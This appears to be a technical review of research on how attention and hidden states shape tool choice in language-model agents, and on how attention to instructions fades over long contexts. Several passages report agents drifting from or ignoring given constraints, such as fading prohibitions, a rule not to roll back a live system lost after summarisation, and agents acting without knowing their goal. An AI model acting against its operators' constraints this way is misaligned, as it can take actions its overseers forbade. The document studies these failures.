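Chen's experiment with seven values of δ shows directly that attention to one tool definition can have a large effect on which tool a model picks. It is harder to tell whether this effect explains real failures, because most of the failures that Chen repaired seem to come from the method used to identify the model's choice.

### Scoring tool names

In most of the reweighting runs, the model never writes a tool call. Chen instead ranks the tools by the average log-probability per token of each tool's opening, such as `cancel_event(`. This scoring always produces an answer, even when a strong intervention would make the model write nonsense. It also reveals shifts in preference too small to change a written call.

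The averaging is meant to be fair to long names. The log-probability of a whole name is a sum in which every token counts against it, so without a correction the shortest name would often win. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists division by the number of tokens as one option. Others are to divide by the number of bytes, or to subtract the log-probability that the answer has without the question. The choice matters, because different corrections can pick different winners. Suppose the calendar agent gives these invented log-probabilities:

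| Opening of the call | Log-probability of each token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel_event(` | −1.2, −0.6, −0.3 | −2.1 | −0.70 |
| `delete_reminder(` | −1.8, −0.4, −0.01, −0.09 | −2.3 | −0.58 |

The correct opening, `cancel_event(`, is more likely as a whole (12% versus 10%), and so is its first token. But the average over tokens is higher for `delete_reminder(`, because the later tokens of a long name are almost certain once the first is there, which raises the average. Constrained scoring can therefore count an agent that writes the right call as a failure.

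### Results at seven strengths

The 13,440 trials used prompts with six tools. When attention to the correct tool was lowered with a δ of −12, the four models chose it in 19% of trials, about as often as they would by guessing. With a δ of 12, they chose it in 97%, and its average probability rose from 0.18 to 0.90. When Chen raised attention to a wrong tool instead, the correct tool's probability fell to 0.02, so the effect depended on which tool was boosted and could not come from disruption alone.

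The negative half of the range is less informative. A δ of −12 practically hides the tool's definition, so we would expect the model to choose that tool rarely. In a separate set of runs that changed only some layers, the success rate without intervention was 81.7%. If the main runs started from a similar level, about four fifths of the rise from 19% to 97% came from restoring attention that the experiment itself had removed.

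In the layer-restricted runs, boosting attention to the correct tool in only the last quarter of the layers raised success from 81.7% to 99.2%. Boosting it in every layer raised success to only 84.2%, presumably because boosts in the first two quarters did harm. Early layers may still be processing the request's meaning, and a strong boost during that processing makes every later token attend to one tool definition.

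Chen repeated the experiment on seven more models. Phi-3.5 did not respond because its software did not apply the mask. In total, ten models with 3 to 32 billion parameters responded. On Qwen3-8B, success rose from 17.1% to 100% over the range of δ. On xLAM-2-8B, a version of Llama trained specifically to call tools, it rose from 15.8% to 100%, so this kind of training does not remove the effect.

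The correct tool's probability generally rises with δ, but not at every increase, so Chen's description of the response as monotonic is only roughly true. A perfectly monotonic increase would give a rank correlation of 1, and none of the ten models reaches that when the boost is on the correct tool. Eight have correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, but the two largest, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, have 0.61 and 0.64. Too strong a boost may be the reason, since the best setting in the BFCL experiment below was 8, and 12 was already too high.

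Longer tool lists leave more room for improvement. The unmodified success rate of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 55% with 12 tools to 37% with 20. In these tests, a δ of 8 raised success to between 68% and 97% across the two models tested. The effect also appears midway through a multi-step task. On τ-bench, the correct tool's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.85 over the range of δ.

### Attention in 198 failures

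Chen then tested three models on real tool definitions from BFCL, using 300 tasks per model. Constrained scoring picked the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 cases. To test whether these errors occur because the model overlooks the right tool in a crowded prompt, Chen measured how much attention each definition received at the last prompt token.

| Model | Failures | Correct tool got the most attention | Chance | Correct tool got less than the chosen one |
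|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 71% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 86% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 198 | 80% | 21% | 10% |

*Looking Is Not Picking* found that the correct tool received more attention than any other in four out of five failures. In another tenth, the correct tool received more attention than the wrongly chosen tool but less than some third tool. In the remaining tenth, the wrongly chosen tool received more attention than the correct one.

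This is good evidence that neglect did not usually cause these 198 failures, but the prompts were short and defined only about five tools each. In a sample of 40, the median length was 228 tokens, compared with more than 28,000 in the coding session described at the start. A model that reliably finds the right definition among five may still miss it among fifty, and Chen's results with longer lists suggest that the number of tools matters.

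### Repairing the failures

Chen tried six repairs on the same 900 tasks, all of them built around the known correct tool. Two change the prompt, by moving the correct tool's definition to the top of the list or by including it twice. The other four work inside the model or on its output:

- an attention boost with δ = 8 on the whole definition
- the same kind of boost on the description only, leaving out the tool's name
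- a steering vector, added to the residual stream, that points towards the correct tool
- an output bias, which raises the score of the correct tool directly

These are the recovery and damage rates for three of them:

| Repair | Recovery (of 198 failures) | Damage (of 702 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention boost | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| Output bias | 59.1% | 0% |
| Correct tool moved to the top | 18.2% | 5.1% |

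Including the definition twice recovered 16.7% of the failures, slightly less than moving it. The steering vector did about as well as the attention boost. The description-only boost tests whether the full boost works only by making the tool's name easier to copy. It recovered some failures without boosting the name, but it broke 38.7% of the successes, or about 272 tasks. That is more than the number of failures to repair, so accuracy must have fallen. The name therefore seems to account for much of the full boost's effect.

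Chen infers that the fault lies in the readout, the late computation that turns the internal state into a choice, because internal repairs work much better than changes to the prompt. On this account, changing the prompt achieves little because the model has already found the right tool, and the internal repairs work because they act on the step that goes wrong.

However, the two kinds of repair differ in strength as well as in where they act. Moving a definition up the list hints only faintly at the answer, whereas a δ of 8 raises a 2% share of attention to 98%, which nearly dictates it. Naming the correct tool in the prompt would also change the input, and would probably recover far more than 18%. The output bias can hardly do any damage, because raising the score of a tool that already ranks first leaves it first. Its recovery rate depends mainly on how large a bias the experimenter chooses.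 The attention boost isn't confined to the readout either, since Chen applied it to every layer. The finding that boosts work best in the last quarter of the layers is better evidence for a late fault.

Chen also argues that the attention boost and the steering vector repair largely the same failures, although they act on different parts of the computation. The overlap has a Jaccard index of 0.865, which is the number of failures that both repair divided by the number that at least one repairs. This is weak evidence of a shared fault, partly because two methods that each repair most of the failures must overlap heavily. The boost repaired 180 of the 198 failures. If the steering vector also repaired 180, the two would share at least 162, which gives an index of 0.82. Two unrelated methods would share about 164 (0.83), and an index of 0.865 corresponds to 167. The overlap would mean more if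 the steering vector repaired somewhat fewer. With 170 repairs, for example, it would share about 162 with the boost, against 155 expected by chance. Both methods were also given the right answer, so they would tend to repair the same tasks wherever a strong enough push is sufficient.

### Letting the model write the call

A more basic problem is that at least 66% of the failures Chen analysed and repaired come from the scoring protocol. Constrained scoring put the models' accuracy on the 900 tasks at 78.0%, which is 198 failures. When the models wrote their own calls on the same tasks, with no intervention, they named the correct tool 92.9% of the time, so they failed on about 64. Even if all 64 are among the 198, the models named the correct tool on the other 134 (68%). Another of Chen's free-writing runs had an accuracy of 92.6%, which changes the numbers to 67 and 131 (66%).

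The averaging shown above may account for some of them. The position of the name is probably another reason. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, let three models answer BFCL requests freely and found that the text began with the tool's name in only 33 of 1,460 calls. Constrained scoring thus asks how likely the name is at a point where these models seldom write one. The same data confirm that real naming errors are rare, since only 2.1% to 3.8% of the calls that the software could parse named the wrong tool. Llama 3.1 8B made 10 such errors in 469 calls, while Chen's protocol gave it 59 failures in 300 tasks. (The samples of tasks differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.)

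This changes what the 80% finding means. For most of the 198 tasks, attention pointed to the tool that the model would have named anyway, and only the scoring rule gave a different result. The totals don't show how often attention was right in the genuine failures. In about 40 of the 198 tasks, the correct tool did not receive the most attention. Suppose the 198 include all 64 free-writing failures. If all 40 of those tasks are among the 64, attention was right in about 24 of them, or 38%. If all 40 are among the other 134, it was right in all 64.

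Candidate scoring can mislead on other tasks too. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied models that name a former office-holder although they have also learned the newer one. Adding a date to the question made the newer name score higher in 61% to 81% of such cases, but when the models wrote their answers freely, they gave the newer name only 1% to 15% of the time. Scoring made adding a date look more effective than it was, whereas in Chen's baseline it made the models look worse than they were.

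Chen also repeated the attention boost with free writing. In the last column, a call counts as correct only if its arguments are also correct.

| δ | Right name | Recovery (names) | Damage (names) | Right name and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | – | – | 63% |
| 1 | 95% | 56% | 2% | 61% |
| 2 | 94% | 67% | 4% | 59% |
| 4 | 61% | 48% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 | 20% | 25% | 80% | 7% |

At δ = 8, accuracy is 95.9% under constrained scoring but 20% in free writing, probably because constrained scoring only ranks the names. A model too disrupted to write a sensible call can still give the highest score to the name in the boosted definition. The same kind of damage is probably present, but not visible, at the upper end of the dose-response curves.

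Chen singles out δ = 2 as the calibrated setting, with a recovery of 0.67 and damage of 0.04. That is about 43 names repaired and 33 broken, a difference that could easily be due to chance by McNemar's test. A δ of 1 looks better, with about 36 repaired and 17 broken, although picking the best of four strengths after seeing the results makes it look slightly better than it is. A small boost may therefore improve the choice of tool slightly, although there was little room for improvement.

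Raising attention to a tool's definition does not improve the arguments in the call. At δ = 2, argument accuracy drops from 63% to 59%. Chen calls this effect "net-zero" because recovery and damage are both 13%, but the unmodified models had about 567 correct calls and 333 incorrect ones, so equal rates mean about 74 calls broken and 43 repaired. Chen attributes the lack of improvement to arguments coming from the user's request, not from the tool definition. Since the attention weights sum to one, extra attention to the definition also leaves less for the request.

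### Evidence from hidden states

Chen credits the readout account to two studies of the residual stream. Those studies do not use Chen's averaged scores, so they could support the account even if most of the 198 failures are artificial.

Wu and colleagues computed a vector for each tool by running a few example requests and averaging the hidden states at the last prompt token, just before the tool's name. Adding the difference between two tool vectors to the hidden state should move the model from one tool to the other. On a list of 15 tools, this switched the complete name in 56% to 78% of the pairs tested across eight models. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The success rate again depends on what counts as a switch. On one list of real tools, Gemma 3 4B produced the right first part of the name in all 30 trials, but the complete name in only 37% of them.

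At the last layer, such a vector might only raise the score of the target's name, much like Chen's output bias. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing it with a vector designed to do only that. At each model's best middle layer, the tool vectors switched 51 to 140 of 210 pairs, depending on the model, while the score-raising vector switched 2 to 63. So the internal state carries information about the choice of tool well before the model turns it into a word.

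The readout account depends on failed calls in which the hidden state still indicates the right tool. If such calls were common, replacing the model's doubtful calls with the tool read from its hidden state should raise accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried this on the 10% of BFCL calls for which the reading was least certain. On Gemma 3 4B, it corrected 1 call and made 19 correct calls wrong. The corresponding counts were 5 and 21 on Gemma 3 12B, and 1 and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B. Their method of reading the state is fairly crude, so the state may encode the right tool in a form it misses. Still, the result counts against the idea that when these models call the wrong tool, their hidden state usually indicates the right one.

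The gap can be much clearer in models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Wu and colleagues also used MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools for each request. On 995 of its requests, the hidden state of the untuned Gemma 3 4B indicated the right tool 47% of the time, but the model wrote it only 6% of the time. In the instruction-tuned version, the two figures were 72% and 71%. The 47% may depend heavily on the wording of the requests, because a small text encoder given only the request identified the right tool 75% of the time, more often than the hidden states of four of the five models did.

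*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the other study that Chen credits, examines whether a model calls a tool at all. A linear probe on the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B distinguished requests that needed a tool from those that did not with an AUROC above 0.99, yet the model called a tool for only 11% of the requests that needed one. When the probe made a high-confidence prediction, the researchers added a vector towards calling if it predicted that a tool was needed, and subtracted the vector if it predicted that none was. Calls on requests that needed a tool rose to 35%, and false alarms fell from 15% to 5%.

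Two controls make it convincing that steering caused the increase in needed calls. A random vector of the same size did not increase the number of needed calls the model made, and adding the steering vector without consulting the probe raised false alarms to 50%. But the model still missed about two thirds of the needed calls after steering, and the share of calls with a valid tool name dropped from 96% to 74%.

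Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found a similar switch in Qwen3-8B. They built pairs of programming requests that differ only in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", so that the first request leads to a tool call and the second to an ordinary reply. They then averaged the differences between the paired requests' hidden states at layer 24 to get a vector, and tested it on long customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it induced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector changed at most 1.5%.

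In this study's account, instructions about the format of a call make the model tend to call a tool, and verbs like "discuss" suppress that tendency. Both this study and *ASA* show that a late internal state can determine whether a call happens. These results support a readout account of missed calls better than a readout account of wrong tool choices, because a model can have a simple switch for calling and still choose among tools in a quite different way.

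### A selector without the answer key

The attention boost can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct tool. Chen therefore built a selector that works without this knowledge. Among the three tools with the highest constrained scores, it picks the one that receives the most attention at the last prompt token. It overrides the model's first choice only when the model is uncertain, meaning that the gap between the model's two highest scores is below that model's median gap.

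On the near-synonym tasks, a selector that always followed attention improved Llama-3.1-8B by 19.9 points but made Qwen2.5-3B worse by 4.7. When the selector followed attention only in uncertain cases, all four models gained between 8.5 and 12.6 points. Chen also tried boosting attention to each of the three candidates in turn and choosing the one that then had the highest probability. This lowered accuracy by 32 points, since a boost can make a wrong tool the most probable as easily as the right one.

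The selector raised accuracy by 11.9 points on BFCL and by 14.9 points on Seal-Tools, another public set of tool-calling tasks. Choosing the threshold on half of the BFCL tasks and testing on the other half gave almost the same gain (12.1 points), so the result does not depend on fitting the threshold to the test tasks. The table compares the selector with constrained scoring alone and with the names the models wrote freely.

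| Benchmark and model | Constrained scoring | With the selector | Free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| BFCL, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| BFCL, all three | 78.0% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Seal-Tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.6% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| Seal-Tools, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Seal-Tools, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
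| Seal-Tools, all three | 75.9% | 90.7% | 92.1% |

In five of the six comparisons, the model does better when it writes the call freely than when it uses constrained scoring with the selector. The selector fixed 128 BFCL tasks, but the model had failed at most about 64 of them in free writing. So at least half of the fixes were for tasks that the model failed only under constrained scoring. The fixes show that attention at the last prompt token carries usable information about the right tool, which is a more modest result than improving an agent.

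The difference is larger for complete calls. When the model wrote freely, 57.2% of its BFCL calls had the right name and arguments. When Chen forced it to begin with the name that the selector chose, only 38.1% did. Forcing the correct name every time raised this only to 40.9%, so the forcing itself caused most of the drop. Chen attributes this to the model being pulled out of its usual format for calls.

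Giving the attention-based choice as a one-line hint in the prompt avoids the problem. The model then wrote the whole call itself, and 59.0% of the calls were right, 1.8 points more than without a hint. The gain could be due to chance (p = 0.06), although the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved by 6.0 points. Attention-based hints may be most useful for models that are poor at choosing tools.

### Tasks with several steps

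This is the selector that lowered accuracy by 27 points on τ-bench's airline tasks, where Chen followed 120 simulated customers through three or four steps each. Attention at the last prompt token was a poor guide to the right tool at these steps (AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.73). The median threshold may have made matters worse, because it treats half of a model's decisions as uncertain even if nearly all are right. Three of the five models Chen tested on these tasks chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

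Boosting attention to the correct tool worked very well on the same tasks. Changing attention can therefore strongly influence a choice even when unaltered attention is almost useless for finding the right answer.

Using hidden states to correct tool choices has not solved the problem either. On the same airline tasks, Wu and colleagues let agents run freely and replaced the chosen tool whenever the hidden state indicated a different one that fitted the call's format. Replacements based on the last layer's state changed the share of completed tasks by between −30 and +5 percentage points, depending on the model. Each model ran only 20 tasks, so the smaller changes may well be noise.

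## Fading attention to instructions in long contexts

Most of the tool-selection tasks above fit into a few hundred tokens. Real agents often run for much longer, and they usually receive their instructions once, near the start. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a typical case in which a safety rule for a robot arm appears near the beginning of the conversation, tens of thousands of tokens before the arm nears the obstacle. If the agent then ignores the rule, one possible explanation is that attention to it has faded. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect attention to fade, but the evidence that fading explains failures is mixed.

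### Dilution

Suppose that t further tokens follow an instruction of P tokens, and that a head gives every token the same attention logit. Each of the P + t tokens then has a weight of 1/(P + t), so the instruction's share is

p(t) = P / (P + t)

A 500-token instruction receives 50% of the attention after 500 more tokens and 5% after 9,500 more. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) calls this effect dilution.

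Real heads do not spread their attention evenly. If the logit of each instruction token is higher than all the others by b, the share becomes

p(t) = P·e^b / (P·e^b + t)

With b = 4, the same instruction still has 74% of the attention after 9,500 tokens, and its share falls to 5% only after about 520,000. A bounded preference for the instruction therefore delays dilution but can't prevent it.

Xiang proves that such a limit exists for most current designs, but it can be too high to matter. In the first layers of Pythia-160m, a trained model with 160 million parameters, the highest logit that a query produces is typically 17 or 18 above the lowest, so the largest attention weight is more than ten million times the smallest. The proof then guarantees fading only in texts far longer than any Xiang tested, so researchers have to measure whether attention to an instruction fades at ordinary lengths.

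### Drift from a system prompt

Much of this discussion began with a 2024 study by Li and colleagues. They let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the latest message to it with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then scored the reply from 0 to 1, for the French prompt by estimating the probability that the reply was in French. The original conversation continued without the probe, so the tests did not affect it.

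One test used 100 system prompts and averaged scores over 200 conversations between two chatbots. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its own system prompt and began to follow the other chatbot's prompt. It also drifted when the other chatbot had no system prompt, so the drift did not depend on a competing instruction. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by about 10%.

Li and colleagues recorded the attention head described earlier in 12 conversations. Its attention to the system prompt fell between turns but hardly at all during replies. The near-constant attention during replies does not fit simple dilution. Under uniform attention, a system prompt with 100 of 1,000 tokens has a 10% share, and a 300-token reply should lower that to 7.7%. The two speakers are copies of the same model, so their messages are probably similar in length, and dilution should lower the share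 about as much during a reply as during the message before it.

Li and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. They prove that, in a simplified model without feed-forward networks, the vectors of tokens the model writes stay within roughly the same narrow range of directions as those of the system prompt. Text from the other speaker can add new directions, which might draw attention away from the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the proof doesn't derive the attention shares. The link between attention and drift is also indirect, because the attention head they tracked belongs to LLaMA2-7B, a much smaller model than the one that drifted.

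Their remedy, split-softmax, uses the power formula given earlier to raise the system prompt's share of attention in every head. They compared it on LLaMA2-chat-70B with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages, and the other runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered it more. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the chatbot at least as close to its system prompt as the other two did.

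However, its advantage came early in the conversation, and repeating the instructions worked better in later turns. Both results are compatible with dilution, since each repetition adds new instruction tokens. But the comparison used only five system prompts, one from each category, and it doesn't show that lost attention caused the original drift.

### What remains of the prompt in the hidden state

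A prompt can influence a later token through information the model still carries internally or through the text written so far. For example, a reply in French makes further French likely even if the model no longer uses the instruction. To separate these two effects, Xiang ran the model on two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written passage, and subtracted one run's residual stream from the other's at every token of the passage. Since the passage is identical, any difference must come from the prompts.

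Xiang averages the difference over windows of 16 tokens and keeps the part that is common to eight different passages. Its size shrinks approximately as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. An exponent of 0 means no fading, and uniform dilution gives an exponent that approaches 1. These are averages over four kinds of prompt pairs, including paraphrases and translations:

| Model | First layer | Last layer measured | Same late layer before training |
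|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 | 0.55 | – |

Surprisingly, training makes the prompt's influence fade faster in the late layers. When the distance from the prompt grows 64-fold, an exponent of 0.66 leaves 6% of the original difference, while 0.36 leaves 22%. The rate hardly depends on how different the prompts are. In trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word.

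To find out why, Xiang split each attention head's contribution to the difference into a direct part, where the current token attends to the prompt itself, and a relayed part, where it attends to later tokens that already carry some of the prompt's content. In untrained Pythia-160m, the relayed part makes up 73% to 97% of the late difference (measured by its square) from the second layer onwards, and it hardly fades in the deeper layers. Between training steps 128 and 512 of 143,000, the relayed part starts to fade faster.

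In the finished model, the two paths no longer add up simply. Their exponents in the last layer are 0.41 and 0.23, but the exponent for the whole difference is 0.65. The whole difference fades faster than either path's contribution because the two contributions point in partly opposite directions and partly cancel.

Raw attention weights therefore do not reliably measure how much information from the prompt remains. In Xiang's measurements, attention to the prompt predicted the rate of fading only around steps 512 to 1,000 of training. Before that, it did not capture prompt information relayed through later tokens. After that, much of the attention went to sinks inside the prompt, such as the first token and punctuation, which carried nothing specific to the prompt. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) treats a fall in the last layer's average attention to the prompt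 as a sign that a model is making less use of its instructions. Xiang's evidence suggests that this measure could fall while later tokens still carry the instruction, or stay high after the instruction's content has faded.

Xiang also let models write freely and trained a classifier to identify the prompt from only a short window of the generated text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect small details, paraphrases or genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m (chance is 50%). An instruction that visibly affects every sentence may therefore continue to have an effect because the text already written reinforces it.

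### Cancelling dilution

For a causal test, Xiang added a bias to the logits of the prompt tokens that grows with the length of the text:

δ(t) = s · log[(P + t) / P]

Under uniform attention and with s = 1, this changes the prompt's share to (P + t)/(P + 2t), which approaches one half instead of zero. After 9,500 tokens, the bias would be 3.0 and the 500-token instruction would have 51% of the attention. As a placebo, Xiang applied a boost of the same average strength to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows the results for the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, including the rise in perplexity, which means the model predicts text less well.

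| s | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

At full strength, the placebo had 30% of the real boost's effect. Xiang attributes this to the text just after the prompt, which already carries some of the prompt's content, so the placebo strengthens the relay path. The placebo is therefore not inert, which makes it a harder comparison for the prompt boost to beat. The prompt boost still does much better for a similar rise in perplexity. At s = 0.75, it lowers the exponent to 0.36 and raises perplexity by 7.1%, while the placebo lowers the exponent only to 0.53 and raises perplexity by 10.3%. Some of the rise in perplexity occurs because the passages are unrelated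 to the prompts, so extra attention to the prompt doesn't help predict them.

Xiang also tuned the boost separately for each head to try to stop attention to a typical prompt token from declining. The difference between the two runs then grew slightly with distance instead of shrinking. However, perplexity rose by at least 140%, so the model was hardly working normally.

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these models. The experiment shows that extra attention to the prompt preserves more of its content, but a boost that grows with distance would offset any gradual loss of attention, whatever its cause. For example, the first layer of Pythia-160m learns during training to attend more to recent tokens, and the boost counteracts that too. The evidence for dilution is stronger in untrained models, where attention is close to uniform and Xiang's equations for uniform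 attention match the Pythia measurements well.

### Following an instruction for longer

Xiang then tested whether a boost makes models follow a system prompt to answer only in French. With s = 0.5, the share of 2,048-token outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. A constant boost with the same average strength did just as well.

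The share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. The constant boost caused less discussion of the instruction.

A test with eight-turn conversations avoids the forced length. The user asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model in English for one chapter of a story after another.

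| Boost on the system prompt | Conversations entirely in French (of 32) |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Growing, s = 0.1 | 27 |
| Constant, same average | 27 |
| Growing, s = 0.25 | 29 |
| Constant, same average | 28 |

Xiang acknowledges that these differences are too small to be more than a trend. Echoing in the later turns stayed at its normal level. If growing dilution were the main problem, a boost that grows with it should work better than a constant one. Xiang found no clear advantage for the growing boost and concludes that the benefit comes from extra attention to the instruction in general. The unboosted model also didn't drift steadily, as its share of French was 90% in the first turn and between 81% and 87% afterwards.

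These results are only indirect evidence about why agents fail. The largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the models used to measure the exponents had no instruction tuning. The passages were human-written, although a preliminary run with model-written text gave exponents within 0.1 of those from the human-written passages. Xiang did not measure success on agent tasks. French is also a special case because Xiang's classifier shows that language persists through the text, whereas a rule such as "never delete files" leaves no such trace while the agent obeys it.

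### Tests on agents

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured attention and success in eight environments, including household tasks, online shopping and games. As the history grew, the system prompt's share of attention fell and the share going to the agent's own earlier replies rose. Much of the attention to those replies followed a diagonal pattern, in which each token of a new reply attends to tokens at about the same position in earlier ones, which suggests that the agent was copying itself.

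They then shortened the history. One method keeps the latest six rounds. Another lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then clears all but the latest. These are average scores over the eight environments:

| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

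Clearing also raised attention to the system prompt and lowered diagonal attention by 7%. This fits the fading explanation, but deleting old rounds undoes dilution and also removes earlier mistakes and material to copy. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the models to prefer the actions they would choose with a short history. With the full history still in the prompt, this training raised Qwen's average to 59.0, while Llama's slipped to 47.9. Copying may therefore explain part of the loss for Qwen. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites an earlier study of simulated stock trading in which Arike and colleagues also named pattern-matching as the main reason agents drift from their goals.

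The results in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) are hard to explain by dilution alone. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session and read a file with eight formatting rules at turn 2. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed five of those rules when it wrote a long report at different turns.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
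|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution but did not measure attention. All the rules were in the same file, so dilution should have weakened them about equally. Gamage emphasises that requirements last while prohibitions fade, but two of the four prohibitions in the table barely faded. The two that faded were against formatting that models often use in technical reports. Perhaps a weakened instruction fails first when it opposes a strong habit. The model's own replies probably matter too, because each one that includes the incident number or uses bullet points is an example for the next.

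Gamage also added 20 definitions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, to the prompt. This raised the share of runs with a broken rule in two other models, by 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 in Llama 3.3 70B. Prompt length alone does not explain the increase, because neutral definitions that were slightly longer accounted for 38% of it in Gemini and none of it in Llama.

The position of an instruction can strongly affect whether agents follow it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where the agent's experience from earlier in the conversation was out of date. When the final task message told agents to check the documentation before changing any data, they always did so and succeeded 99% of the time. When the instruction was in the system prompt, they checked in 4% of the runs and succeeded in 29%. Fading attention would produce this difference, but moving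 the instruction to the final message also ties it to the current request and makes it part of the user's message. The experiment did not measure attention, so it cannot separate these explanations.

An agent can also fail to follow an instruction it has just restated. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* describes a Qwen3-8B agent trained to restate its task before each action. In one case it restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding into a drawer, the action recorded for a different task. The researchers also replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed the models to ask for clarification. In the household environment, GPT-5.6-Sol still chose an action in 81% of its responses. Evidently, an agent's surroundings can suggest a next step so strongly that it acts without knowing its goal.

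The clearest evidence that agents can fail to follow an instruction even when their attention to it has barely faded comes from robots. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, changed the instruction while a robot arm was moving. Two models followed the new instruction in all 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later. In an example with the model π0.5, attention to the instruction was still at 92% of its starting level just before the switch, yet the robot's action showed only 13% of the necessary change in direction.

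They attribute this to each training episode having a single instruction. Once the arm is heading for an object, the arm's position reveals the task, so the model can predict the right action without using the instruction. *DERAIL* (2026) similarly found that, inside π0.5, differences between instructions persisted throughout the part of the model that processes language but became much weaker in the part that produces actions.

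Finally, the instruction may no longer be in the prompt. Agent software often replaces a long history with a summary to save space. In the examples in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), runs of the same task begin with identical steps and diverge only after information about a constraint, such as an order not to roll back a live system, has disappeared. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift from cases where the goal is present but attention fails to connect it to the right object. Reweighting attention cannot restore an instruction that the summary left out, so the first thing to check in a long run that went wrong is whether the instruction was still in the prompt.

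## Why attention weights and influence on the output can differ

A model controlling a robot arm can attend to an instruction almost as much as before and still not follow it. This can happen because of the vectors that an attention head copies and the way later layers respond. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how far this undermines attention weights as explanations, and a 2026 experiment extends the argument to models that generate text.

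### What a head copies

Let W be the learned matrix that maps a head's weighted average of value vectors back to the residual stream. Multiplying each value vector by W first gives the same result, so token j adds this to the residual stream at position t:

a(t, j) × f(j), where f(j) = W v(j)

The attention weight a(t, j) is only one of the two factors. Suppose a head in the calendar agent attends to two tokens, and each transformed value vector f(j) has two numbers. The first raises the score of `cancel_event`, and the second does not affect the choice of tool.

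| Token | Weight | f(j) | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 |
| "cancel" | 0.2 | (3, 0) | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 |

The line break has four times the attention weight of "cancel", but "cancel" adds two and a half times as much to the score of the right tool.

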